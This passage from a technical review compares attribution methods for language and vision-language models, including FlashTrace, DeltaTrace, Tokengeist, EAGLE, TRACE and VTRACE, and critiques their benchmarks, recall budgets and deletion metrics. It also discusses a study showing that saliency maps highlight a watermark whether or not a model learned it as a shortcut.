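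A recall below 10% is no better than random. But the pilot used only one example, so it illustrates the problem without showing how large it usually is. The paper is also inconsistent about which method produced the figure. In the main text it is AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, but in an appendix it is a method that removes parts of the prompt one at a time.

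### How FlashTrace follows the credit back

An obvious remedy is to attribute the answer to the reasoning tokens, and then attribute each important reasoning token to the prompt. Standard methods need a separate pass for every token they explain, so this can take hours for a few hundred reasoning tokens. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens in one pass:

1. In each layer, add up the vectors that the model computes for all tokens in the span. Call the sum Y.
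2. For each earlier token, add up everything it contributes to the tokens in the span. Call this sum Z.
3. Score the earlier token by how much smaller Y would be without Z.
4. Normalise these scores and add them over all layers.

With ‖·‖₁ for the sum of a vector's absolute values, the score in the third step is

score = max(0, ‖Y‖₁ − ‖Y − Z‖₁)

If Y is (4, 2) and Z is (3, −1), then Y − Z is (1, 3), and the score is 6 − 4 = 2. The shortcut works because an attention head passes the same vector from an earlier token to every later token, scaled by a different attention weight each time, so FlashTrace can add the weights first and compute the vector once. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while information flow routes (IFR), the older method it builds on, took over 38 minutes.

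To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the calculation. The first pass explains the answer. The second pass explains the reasoning tokens, each weighted by the score it received in the first pass. If w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the scores of the prompt tokens in successive passes, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of attribution that went to the reasoning, then

final scores = w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the attribution to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second pass gives 30% of the reasoning's share to the prompt. The prompt's total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37. Pan and colleagues stop after the second pass by default.

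The table shows recall (%) in the top 10% of the prompt. The method in the last column removes one sentence at a time and gives all its tokens the same score.

| Task | FlashTrace | IFR | AttnLRP | Removing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles, 2 keys | 48.3 | 47.1 | 21.5 | 39.1 |
| Needles, 8 keys | 7.5 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Needles, 2 values | 55.6 | 57.5 | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| Needles, 8 values | 20.4 | 17.9 | 15.9 | 8.0 |
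| Variable tracking, 3 chains of 2 | 69.8 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 6.0 |
| Variable tracking, 1 chain of 10 | 51.4 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 | 26.8 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

FlashTrace is far ahead on variable tracking but close to IFR on most needle tasks. With eight keys, all four methods score below the 10% that a random ranking would achieve. The removal method probably does poorly because the model's reasoning stays in place when a needle is removed, so the model can still get the number from that reasoning and the answer hardly changes.

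The comparison favors FlashTrace in one respect. Pan and colleagues applied the older methods only to the answer and discarded any credit assigned to the reasoning. But their deletion test measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, so it scores the older methods partly on text they were not used to explain.

It is also unclear how much the recursion helps. On MoreHopQA, another set of multi-step questions, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one extra pass and 0.133 with three. Pan and colleagues describe the first extra pass as a significant improvement, but only their magnitude-aligned score improved, from 0.209 to 0.205. IFR's deletion area was 0.146, so FlashTrace was already ahead on this dataset without recursion, probably because it treats the answer as one span. Pan and colleagues did not repeat this comparison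 for recall.

*Tracing the Evidence* argues that a limited number of passes still gives too little credit to the original evidence, so it adds up all direct and indirect paths instead. This would matter less if models return to their inputs while reasoning, because one extra pass could then reach much of the evidence directly. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which measures how much each reasoning step depends on earlier ones, found signs that models do this in the middle and late stages of reasoning.

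### How DeltaTrace divides a measured change

DeltaTrace, published in October 2026, avoids the problem by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. When the model first writes the number for X in its reasoning, it has to get the number from the prompt, so a method that explains the reasoning can credit the needle at that point. But the method also credits prompt tokens for their influence on digressions that had no effect on the answer.

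*DeltaTrace* starts from F, the log-probability of the whole response summed over its tokens, which anyone with access to the model can measure. It computes F for the original prompt and again, with the same response, for a reference in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the prompt tokens to be explained. It then divides the difference, ΔF, among the prompt tokens.

To divide it, the method works backwards through the network, as gradient methods do, but uses the slope between the two runs. If a neuron's input changes from a₀ to a₁ and its output from h₀ to h₁, the slope is (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀). Multiplying this slope by the input's change gives the input's credit. In the one-input model whose output levels off, x therefore gets the full credit of 1, as it does with integrated gradients.

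Attention needs an extra rule because the attention weights and the vectors they multiply change at the same time. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 10 to 20, so their product rises from 2 to 12. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity. It attributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the change in value and 15 × 0.4 = 6 to the change in weight, which add up to the full change of 10.

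Because every step preserves the total, the signed scores of all prompt tokens add up to ΔF. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace with one extra pass.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had higher recall than FlashTrace on all six needle tasks, by 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points. The table also shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

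| Needle task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | Deletion area, FlashTrace | Deletion area, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 46.3% | 67.2% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 4 keys | 39.6% | 47.2% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| 8 keys | 7.7% | 13.6% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| 2 values | 53.5% | 77.8% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| 4 values | 49.4% | 56.8% | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| 8 values | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.183 | 0.116 |

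### When recall and deletion disagree

On the three multi-query tasks, DeltaTrace finds more of the needles but FlashTrace has the better deletion score. The same happens on all three tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that replaces part of its attention with a running memory, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of passes does not explain the result either. FlashTrace's recall in the table comes from three extra passes and its deletion area from one, but Pan and colleagues report nearly the same recall with one extra pass, at 48.3%, 41.3% and 7.5%.

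The result is more surprising because the deletion test suits DeltaTrace. The test masks tokens as DeltaTrace does and measures the log-probability that DeltaTrace divides up.

The two scores may conflict because the question affects them differently. A multi-query question lists several keys, and the model's reasoning probably repeats them. Deleting a key from the question could therefore make the response much less probable, which improves the deletion score. Recall counts only the needles, so every question token in the top 10% takes a place that a needle token could have had. A multi-value question names only one key, which would explain why the conflict does not appear there. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a deletion test that leaves the question intact would show whether it is right.

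Results on variable tracking indirectly support this explanation. With three chains and a budget of 10%, IFR had a recall of 14% in Pan and colleagues' test and 81% in *DeltaTrace*'s. *DeltaTrace* ranks only the tokens of the passage in this task, whereas Pan and colleagues rank the whole input. IFR may have found the right chain in both tests but ranked the question and instructions above it in Pan and colleagues' test. When only the passage is ranked, FlashTrace averages 77% over the four variable-tracking tasks, slightly behind IFR and AttnLRP at 79%, and DeltaTrace reaches 88%. FlashTrace's large lead on variable tracking therefore depends on counting tokens from the question as wrong, although the question influences what the model writes.

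### What a budget of 10% allows

The top 10% of a 1,024-token prompt is 102 tokens. If each needle sentence has 20 tokens, two needles fill 40 of those places, but eight would need 160. Even a perfect ranking could then reach a recall of only 102 / 160 = 64% with eight needles. This limit explains some of the fall from 67% with two needles to 14% with eight, but the fall is much larger than the limit alone would cause.

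Neither paper reports precision. Pan and colleagues call their score "a direct measure of precision" in the main text, but the formula in the appendix is recall. With two needles of 20 tokens each, DeltaTrace's recall of 67% would mean about 27 correct tokens out of 102 selected, a precision of 0.26. FlashTrace's 46% would mean about 18 correct tokens and a precision of 0.18. A reader would have to look through 75 to 84 irrelevant tokens to find part of the evidence.

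In *DeltaTrace*, the budget also varies by task: 10% for variable tracking with chains of two or four, 20% for chains of six and 30% for chains of ten. A larger budget is reasonable for longer chains because they contain more evidence, but it also raises the chance level. Recall of 94% on chains of two is more than nine times chance, while 91% on chains of ten is only three times chance. The average recall of 88% combines results with these different chance levels.

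For HotpotQA, *DeltaTrace* ranks whole sentences, lets each method select 30% of the passage, and counts an example as a success only if the selection contains every supporting fact. On the older model, DeltaTrace and IFR each succeeded on 41 of 48 examples, AttnLRP on 42 and FlashTrace on 36. On the newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace succeeded on 46 and FlashTrace on 28. That gap is large, but the comparison does not include IFR or AttnLRP, which did at least as well as DeltaTrace on the older model.

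### A paragraph with the answer in its second half

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* tests whether a method can ignore irrelevant text that reads naturally. Each of its 2,000 paragraphs joins part of a story to a passage from a science quiz, followed by the quiz question. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves. The question is where photosynthesis takes place, so only the second half matters. The methods explain the first token of the answer.

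Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, marked the tokens in the second half that the answer requires, and the ground truth contains the tokens that both marked. Their agreement was high, with an F1 of 0.91. The score is

alignment = attribution on marked tokens − attribution on the first half

The attribution over the paragraph adds up to 1. A method that puts 0.6 on the marked tokens, 0.1 on the story and 0.3 elsewhere would score 0.5.

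On Llama-3.1-70B, the paper reports scores of 5.10 for its own method, 3.78 for ReAgent (which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives), and −0.28 for integrated gradients. The stated formula cannot produce a score above 1, so the published values must include some other scaling. The size of the differences therefore has no clear meaning, but a negative score still suggests that a method put more weight on the story than on the evidence.

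The evidence is always in the second half, right before the question. A method that favors recent tokens would therefore score well without identifying the evidence. Putting the science passage first in half of the paragraphs would reveal this bias.

### Tracing a claim through a conversation

An AI agent that talks to a customer and searches a database produces a longer chain than a single block of reasoning. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on an earlier decision about eligibility, which combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record. The agent had found the record using an ID that the customer gave near the start. A single attribution pass gives its highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about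 insurance.

Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Their method, Tokengeist, can use any attribution method as its base and applies it repeatedly:

1. Score all earlier turns for their influence on the claim and keep up to three.
2. Stop at turns written by the user or contained in the system's instructions.
3. For a tool's output, go back to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
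4. For a turn that the agent wrote, treat the whole turn as the new claim and repeat, up to a depth of eight.

It then removes weak links, keeping those that score at least 85% as high as the strongest link from the same turn.

The test set has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. Source recall is the share of original sources, such as the customer's ID, that a method reaches. Tang and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 11–38% to 82–94%, although some combinations fall outside those ranges. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the longer conversations, which average 27 turns, except in the text-similarity row, which averages four models. F1 here covers all the turns in the chain.

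| Base method | Source recall, one pass | Source recall, repeated | F1, one pass | F1, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 18.6% | 89.1% | 24.4% | 67.8% |
| AttnTrace (attention on random parts of the context) | 35.5% | 76.8% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Text similarity | 39.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 26.3% |

A method that visits more turns will reach more sources even if it chooses badly, and the last two rows suggest this happens. Both reach about 77% of the sources, but their low F1 means many of the turns they select are irrelevant. With average attention, F1 nearly triples, so that improvement cannot come only from selecting more turns. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the fixed rule for tool outputs explains the result. Adding the rule to a single pass raised source recall by at most 4 points on the longer conversations, while the full procedure raised it by at least 33.

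The ground truth is less certain here than in tests that plant a needle in the prompt. Four language models drew the chains, and the final version follows a majority vote among three of them. People reviewed a sample of 100 claims and settled the 1.1% of cases on which the models disagreed most. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these annotations may differ from the causes inside the model. GPT-4.1 wrote the longer conversations, but smaller open models computed the attributions. The scores therefore show where the information in a claim appeared earlier, not what GPT-4.1 relied on. For a closed model, that earlier location is often what an auditor can hope to learn.

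Tang and colleagues checked whether the mismatch matters by having Llama and Qwen rewrite the agent's turns and then applying attribution to each model's own text. Repeated attribution still did better than a single pass, but on the shorter conversations a single pass with Llama already found 70% of the sources, compared with 35% on the original transcripts. The two percentages cover different sets of claims, because only claims whose chain was still intact after the rewriting could be scored.

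### Was the inserted sentence all the model used?

A magic number is arbitrary, so the model cannot have learned it in training, and a correct answer shows that the model used the needle. But it may not have used every word. The phrase "The special magic number for" is the same in every needle, and only the key and the number differ. If the key and the number make up 10 of the needle's 20 tokens, a method that finds exactly those 10 could be completely right and still have a recall of 0.5. Scoring the key and the number separately from the rest of the needle would resolve this.

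Questions about the real world have the opposite problem, because the model may not need the passage to answer them. Many language models have learned in training that photosynthesis takes place in leaves, and they may have learned the facts in HotpotQA too. *RULER* lists relying on such knowledge instead of the text as a common failure on long inputs. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) points out more generally that a document and the model's learned knowledge may support the same answer, so support in the document does not show where the answer came from. Researchers could ask the model each question without the passage and keep only the ones it then gets wrong. Bastings and colleagues similarly confirmed that ordinary words did not predict the label in their synthetic texts.

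Needle tasks may also be solvable without looking inside the model. The question names the key, so a simple text search would find the sentence that contains it. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) achieved a perfect score on a related task, retrieving values by their keys, without tracing how the model produced each token. It looks for places in the context where a token from the response appears after similar words. None of the seven methods compared in *DeltaTrace* is a plain text search, so it is unclear how much their access to the model's internals adds on these tasks.

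Distractors of the same form as the decisive passage would make the test harder only if the budget is too small to cover them all. Three of the four variable-tracking tasks have a single chain, so a method that highlights anything resembling an assignment would find the whole ground truth. The fourth has three chains of two assignments. If an assignment takes 10 tokens, all six fit into the top 102 tokens, and a method could reach a recall of 100% without distinguishing the right chain from the other two. If the budget equaled the length of the right chain, a method could reach that recall only by ranking the right chain's tokens above all others.

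## How are explanations of vision-language models scored?

A vision-language model describes images or answers questions about them. It splits the image into patches, turns them into tokens, and generates its response one token at a time, based on the image, the prompt and the response so far. Before researchers can score an explanation, they have to decide which words of the response it should account for.

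### Choosing the words to explain

Suppose a model captions a photograph "A man riding a wave on a surfboard". Once it has written "riding a wave on a", "surfboard" is a likely next word even if the board is out of sight. The model may therefore have predicted the word mostly from the text it had already written, even if a saliency map for "surfboard" looks right because it highlights the board.

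Researchers usually keep the text fixed. They let the model write its caption once, choose a target word, and measure how its probability changes when they alter the image but leave the earlier words in place. If I is the image, the quantity to explain is

s(I) = log P(target word | earlier words, I)

This score measures only the image's direct effect on the target word. It leaves out indirect effects, such as when the model needed the image to write "wave", and "wave" then made "surfboard" likely. FlashTrace follows such effects back through a model's written reasoning.

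Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, use three kinds of target: a single object word, a whole sentence, and the "sensitive" tokens of a sentence, whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the entire image is masked. They also point out that comparing the full image with no image can miss a word that depends on the image. If the word's probability is 0.3 without the image, 0.9 with half of it and 0.3 with all of it, the comparison shows no change. They therefore reveal the image region by region and add up how far the probability lies above its lowest value. Their definition of sensitive tokens still relies on the simpler comparison, so it could miss such a word.

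### Overlap with object masks

In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat overlap with object masks as a measure of plausibility and test faithfulness separately. Their method, ERCR, builds on the logit lens, which computes how strongly the model's internal vector for an image patch would favor the target word as the next output. ERCR averages the resulting maps over three sizes of the same image, then subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier words.

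The overlap score has two parts. For object words, the score is the IoU between the thresholded map and the object's outline. For function words such as "a", a good map should be nearly empty, so the score is the share of the image that stays below a threshold taken from the maps for nouns. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the results for captions that Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, generated for COCO photographs. TAM is an earlier method that also uses the logit lens.

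| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Rollout | 1.3 | 99.5 | 2.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.5 | 62.8 | 29.8 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| ERCR | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

More than half of ERCR's lead over TAM comes from the function words. If ERCR had scored 68.4 on those words, as TAM did, its combined score would be 41.1. This part of the gain is unsurprising, because subtracting the maps of earlier words makes a map emptier by design. The score also relies on the assumption that function words do not depend on the image. That is doubtful for "on", because a model has to use the object's position in the image to choose between "on" and "under".

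The subtraction removes some of the attribution on the objects too. Inside the outlines 42% of it survives, compared with 17% outside.

### Deletion with the text held fixed

Liang and colleagues hide the 10, 20 or 30% of pixels with the highest attribution scores, keep the earlier words fixed, and measure how far the log-probability of an object word falls. The larger the drop, the more faithful they consider the explanation.

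| Model | 10%: TAM | 10%: ERCR | 20%: TAM | 20%: ERCR | 30%: TAM | 30%: ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.942 | 1.205 | 1.587 | 1.885 | 2.182 | 2.403 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.758 | 1.043 | 1.276 | 1.678 | 1.788 | 2.201 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.067 | 1.242 | 1.630 | 1.817 | 2.023 | 2.273 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.968 | 1.260 | 1.860 | 2.192 | 2.571 | 2.941 |

On Qwen2-VL-2B, a log-probability drop of 1.205 leaves the word with about 30% of its original probability, while TAM's drop of 0.942 leaves it with 39%. Hiding a tenth of the image doesn't by itself cause such large drops. On InternVL2.5-8B, hiding the tenth selected using class activation maps lowered the log-probability by only 0.123.

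ERCR also scores better on insertion. It leads TAM by 0.21 to 0.61 at a budget of 10% but by only 0.03 to 0.17 at 30%, so the methods differ mainly in their top-ranked pixels. Part of ERCR's advantage may come from its smoother maps, because deleting one solid patch hides an object that can stay recognisable when the same number of scattered pixels is deleted.

Overlap and deletion rank the three methods in the same order on Qwen2-VL-2B, but they give different gaps between the methods. TAM's overlap for object words is 6.1 points higher than that of class activation maps, but its drop at 10% is only 0.07 higher. ERCR's overlap is 2.0 points higher than TAM's, and its drop is 0.26 higher. A large gain in overlap is therefore a poor guide to how much more the highlighted pixels matter to the model.

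### Searching for regions that matter

Chen and colleagues search for important regions directly. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into 64 regions and looks for a set S that scores well on sufficiency and necessity together:

score of S = Σ p(word | S alone) + Σ [1 − p(word | image without S)]

EAGLE sums both parts of its score over the target words. Adding the two parts together handles redundant evidence better than using either alone. If a photograph shows two cats and either is enough for the word "cat", one cat scores 1 + 0 = 1, because the other cat is still enough when it is removed, and both cats together score 1 + 1 = 2. EAGLE adds one region at a time, always the one that raises the score most, so it would pick the second cat before any background. Ranking all 64 regions this way means trying 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets.

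The table shows areas under the insertion and deletion curves for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. "Best older" is the best result among the earlier methods in the comparison.

| Target | Insertion, best older | Insertion, EAGLE | Deletion, best older | Deletion, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, one object word | 0.577 | 0.811 | 0.317 | 0.213 |
| Captions, sensitive tokens | 0.447 | 0.634 | 0.362 | 0.299 |
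| Captions, all words | 0.561 | 0.701 | 0.507 | 0.460 |
| Visual questions, sensitive tokens | 0.497 | 0.590 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| Visual questions, all words | 0.751 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.700 |

For whole sentences, EAGLE's insertion area is 25% higher than the best older result on captions but only 4% higher on visual questions. Chen and colleagues explain that answers to questions depend more on reasoning and on which words usually come next. They report an average insertion gain of 20.6% for visual questions, but the gain depends on the target. Across the four models, it is 3 to 9% for whole sentences and 12 to 30% for sensitive tokens.

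EAGLE has an advantage in this test because it searches for exactly what insertion and deletion measure. The pointing game is a more independent test. On the same model, EAGLE's highest-scored point fell inside the outline of the named object 74% of the time, compared with 60% for IGOS++, a gradient-based method, and 41% for TAM. But a point outside the outline isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may have recognised the object from its surroundings. EAGLE is slow, taking about seven minutes per explanation, while IGOS++ takes less than one.

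### Fixing the size of the set

Adding regions one at a time can miss the best combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore fix the number of regions, k, and search for a whole set at once. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Draw random sets of exactly k regions, with every region equally likely at first.
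2. Hide the rest of the image and record the probability of the target answer for each set.
3. Keep the sets with the highest probabilities.
4. Make the regions that are common in those sets more likely in the next round, and repeat.
5. Return the best set found in any round.

There are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 of 64 regions, so TRACE cannot guarantee finding the best set. Gu and colleagues estimate how likely it is to find a good one in five rounds of 32 sets. They assume that 0.5% of all sets reach at least 80% of the best possible score. The probability that 160 purely random draws include at least one such set is then 1 − 0.995¹⁶⁰ = 55%. It rises to 88% if they also assume that each round raises the odds of drawing such a set by half.

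TRACE was tested on questions that the model had answered wrongly in RePOPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. A set of image regions counts as a repair if the model answers correctly when it sees only those regions. TRACE repaired 255 of 270 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-3B (94.44%) and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-v1.5-7B (96.00%). IGOS++ repaired 73% and 70% respectively, even though it could use any cut-off in its ranking.

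These rates show that some small part of the image nearly always leads to the right answer, but not that the hidden parts caused the error. TRACE uses the correct answer to choose among many sets, and if the model wrongly reports a spoon, hiding most of the photograph may be enough to change its answer to no. The best of 160 random sets would be a useful comparison. A developer also has to choose k in advance.

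If a user needs a full ranking, a greedy search like EAGLE's can start from TRACE's set. On POPE, the benchmark that RePOPE corrects, this raised the insertion area only from 0.931 to 0.935 for Qwen and from 0.915 to 0.917 for LLaVA. IGOS++ reached 0.775 and 0.788, so using the search made a much larger difference than changing its starting point.

### Ranking patches and words together

Maps over the image alone cannot show whether the model relied more on the image or the question. VTRACE, the path-adding method that *Tracing the Evidence* introduced in September 2026, ranks image and prompt tokens in a single list. It explains the model's whole response, including its written reasoning.

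The tests used Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks, including mathematics problems, university exam questions and puzzles. Compared with the best of seven other methods on each benchmark, VTRACE's average insertion area was 7.1% higher and its average deletion area was 18.0% lower. When only image tokens were ranked and deleted, the improvements were 6.8% for insertion and 9.3% for deletion.

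In one case study, image tokens make up around a quarter of the top 10% of tokens ranked by VTRACE, and almost none of the top 10% for the other methods. *Tracing the Evidence* presents this as a correction of a bias towards text. However, VTRACE sets the balance between image and text in a separate step. It measures how much the response's log-probability drops when padding replaces the image (D_image), the text (D_text) or both (D_both). The image's contribution is its Shapley value, ½ × (D_image + D_both − D_text), and swapping D_image and D_text gives the text's contribution. If the drops are 30, 50 and 60, the contributions are 20 for the image and 40 for the text. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by the same factor so that, in this example, they make up a third of the total.

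The quarter is therefore partly a result of this rescaling, and nobody knows the right proportion. The measured drops are good evidence that the response depends on the image as a whole, but not that it depends on the selected patches in particular. A quarter is not high either. Another example in the paper has an image of 176 patches, and if its question had 60 tokens, about 75% of a random selection would be image tokens. The other methods' near-total preference for text may be a fault, but it could also be partly correct, since one word can carry more information than one patch.

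The rescaling also contributes little to VTRACE's scores. Removing it lowers the insertion area for the joint ranking from 0.610 to 0.602 and doesn't change how the patches rank relative to one another. Removing the indirect paths lowers the area to 0.470. These paths also increase the image's share of the answer's credit before rescaling, from 0.7% with only direct links to 6.2% with paths of up to eight links and 8.5% with all paths.

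### Evidence in one of two inputs

A test could settle such questions if researchers knew which part of the input held the evidence. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) come close with 55 questions about driving scenes filmed by six cameras. Annotators had marked the camera that supports each answer. Javadov and colleagues split the cameras into two groups of three, only one of which included the marked camera, and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

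The test compares a model's stated attribution with its behavioral attribution. For the stated attribution, the model sees both groups of cameras and reports what it would answer with each group alone. For the behavioral attribution, the model is run on each group alone. In both cases, a group gets the credit if its answer matches the model's answer with all six cameras. If both groups match, the result is "either".

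All ten models were more accurate with the marked group than with the other group, by a median of 27.9 percentage points. When an attribution singled out one group, it was the marked group 97.3% of the time in the stated version and 86.9% in the behavioral version. The behavioral version singled out a group in 36% of cases, compared with 58% for the stated version, and gave "either" in 59%.

The stated attribution is better at locating the evidence, but this does not make it more faithful. Javadov and colleagues caution that it can name the marked group even when the prediction did not depend on that group. If a question asks what is behind the car, a model can name the rear cameras from the wording alone. The behavioral version has a weakness that resembles the OR case. On a question with few possible answers, a model may guess the same answer without the evidence as it gives with it, and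 the result is then "either". Some of the behavioral version's apparent errors may also be correct attributions, if the model based its answer on the wrong cameras.

Their other tests give more reason for caution about what models report. With film posters and plot summaries, adding the missing input changed the predicted genres in a median of 70.1% of cases, but the models' reports forecast a change in only 9.6%.

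### How much rests on ground truth

Very little of this evidence comes from comparing an explanation with inputs the model is known to have used. The overlap scores and the pointing game rely on object outlines, and the results for VTRACE and TRACE rely on hiding or restoring parts of the input. *Tracing the Evidence* states that no token-level ground truth exists for the reasoning it explains. The driving questions have annotated evidence with a measured effect on accuracy, but they are used to test models' reports and answers rather than saliency maps. A random choice between the two groups of cameras would also be right half the time.

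Generated scenes like those in CLEVR-XAI would allow a stricter test. Researchers could ask a vision-language model what material a sphere is made of, change only that material, and keep the scenes in which the answer changes to match. The attribution method would then explain the word for the material, with the sphere's pixels as the ground truth. Shadows and reflections outside those pixels could still provide some of the evidence, but the researchers would have shown that the sphere affects the answer.

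## Do attribution maps show what the model learned or what stands out in the input?

A saliency map may highlight a watermark because the model relied on it, or because watermarks are bright and sharp-edged and the attribution method favors such pixels whatever the model learned. *Feature salience*, by Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe, tests these two explanations by giving the same watermark a different role in the training of different models.

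### One watermark in three roles

The researchers made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent logo near the top of the image, so the logo helps to predict the label. In the balanced version, half of each animal's photographs have the logo, so it doesn't help. The third version has no logos. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

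The confounded models did not have to use the watermark, unlike the models in Zhou and colleagues' tests with random labels, so the evidence that they used it has to come from their performance. AUROC here measures how well a model's scores separate dogs from cats.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
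| Balanced images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Images without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer predicted the animal, so they had learned to use it as a shortcut. The balanced models did about equally well on all three test sets. If attribution maps show what a model has learned, the watermark should be much more prominent in the confounded models' maps than in the balanced models' maps.

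### The maps barely separate the shortcut from the harmless mark

The score is the average absolute attribution of the watermark pixels divided by the average over the whole image, so a score of 1 means no preference for the watermark. The watermark covers 1,983 pixels, or 12% of the image, so a score of 2 corresponds to a mass accuracy of about 24%. The table shows mean scores for dog photographs. Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive values back through the network, and ε and αβ are two rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The edge filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no model.

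| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | Models trained without watermarks | Same photographs without the watermark, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04–1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04–1.19 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06–1.21 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97–1.15 |
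| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

All five methods highlight the watermark in all three groups of models. They give it slightly more importance in the confounded models than in the balanced ones, and the most importance in the models trained on data without watermarks.

Whether the test image has a watermark explains 45 to 67% of the variation in the scores (R²), depending on the method, while whether the model was confounded or balanced explains only 2 to 3%. When the models trained without watermarks are included, the training data explain 8 to 31%, but mainly because those models' scores are so high, which is the opposite of what an auditor would expect.

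The figure of 2 to 3% makes the maps look a little worse than they are, because half of the images used to calculate it contain no watermark to highlight. A rough calculation from the published means and standard errors gives about 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for the αβ rule on watermarked images alone. Even so, the difference is visible only when both kinds of model are available, and an auditor with a single model has nothing to compare a score of 1.80 with.

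High scores for the models trained without watermarks are not necessarily errors either. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 on balanced images and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their answers. The balanced and confounded test sets contain equally many watermarks, but in the confounded set most of them are on dogs. The lower AUROC on that set suggests that the watermark made these models more likely to answer "cat". A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show what influenced the output, but it does not prove that the model learned a shortcut. Comparing the maps with the change in output when the watermark is added to a photograph would show how much of the attribution reflects a real effect.

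Using absolute values may also have hidden a difference that signed scores could have revealed. The watermark should usually count as evidence for "dog" in a confounded model but favor neither animal on average in a balanced one. The study covers only one small type of convolutional network and five methods at their default settings. It includes no transformers and neither LIME nor Grad-CAM, so it does not show how common the problem is in today's larger models.

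### Brightness, edges and the reference input

To find out what makes the methods highlight an area, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained models performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, adding the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still highlighted the watermark, as did the edge filter.

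The three methods that changed direction probably did so because they multiply by a pixel's value or by its distance from a reference input of zero. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding, where zero is black, but close to it in the reversed encoding, where zero is white. AttributionLab and CLEVR-XAI found the same dependence on the reference for integrated gradients, and a grey reference might reduce it. This dependence cannot explain why deconvolution and the αβ rule highlight the watermark in both encodings.

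A second experiment in *Feature salience* changed the lightness of whole images. Models had to distinguish 15,000 photographs of animals from 15,000 of vehicles. For the confounded models, the researchers darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. These models' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on images where lightness did not predict the class, so this shortcut was even stronger than the watermark.

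Darkness and brightness were equally informative to the confounded models, so the lightness channel should have gained importance in both darkened and brightened images. With four of the five methods, it gained importance in brightened images and lost importance in darkened ones, whatever the models had been trained on. Only deconvolution behaved as expected, giving lightness more importance for both kinds of image in the confounded models and showing no noticeable difference in the others. But deconvolution failed the watermark test, so it is hard to recommend on this result alone.

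### How a conspicuous target inflates recall

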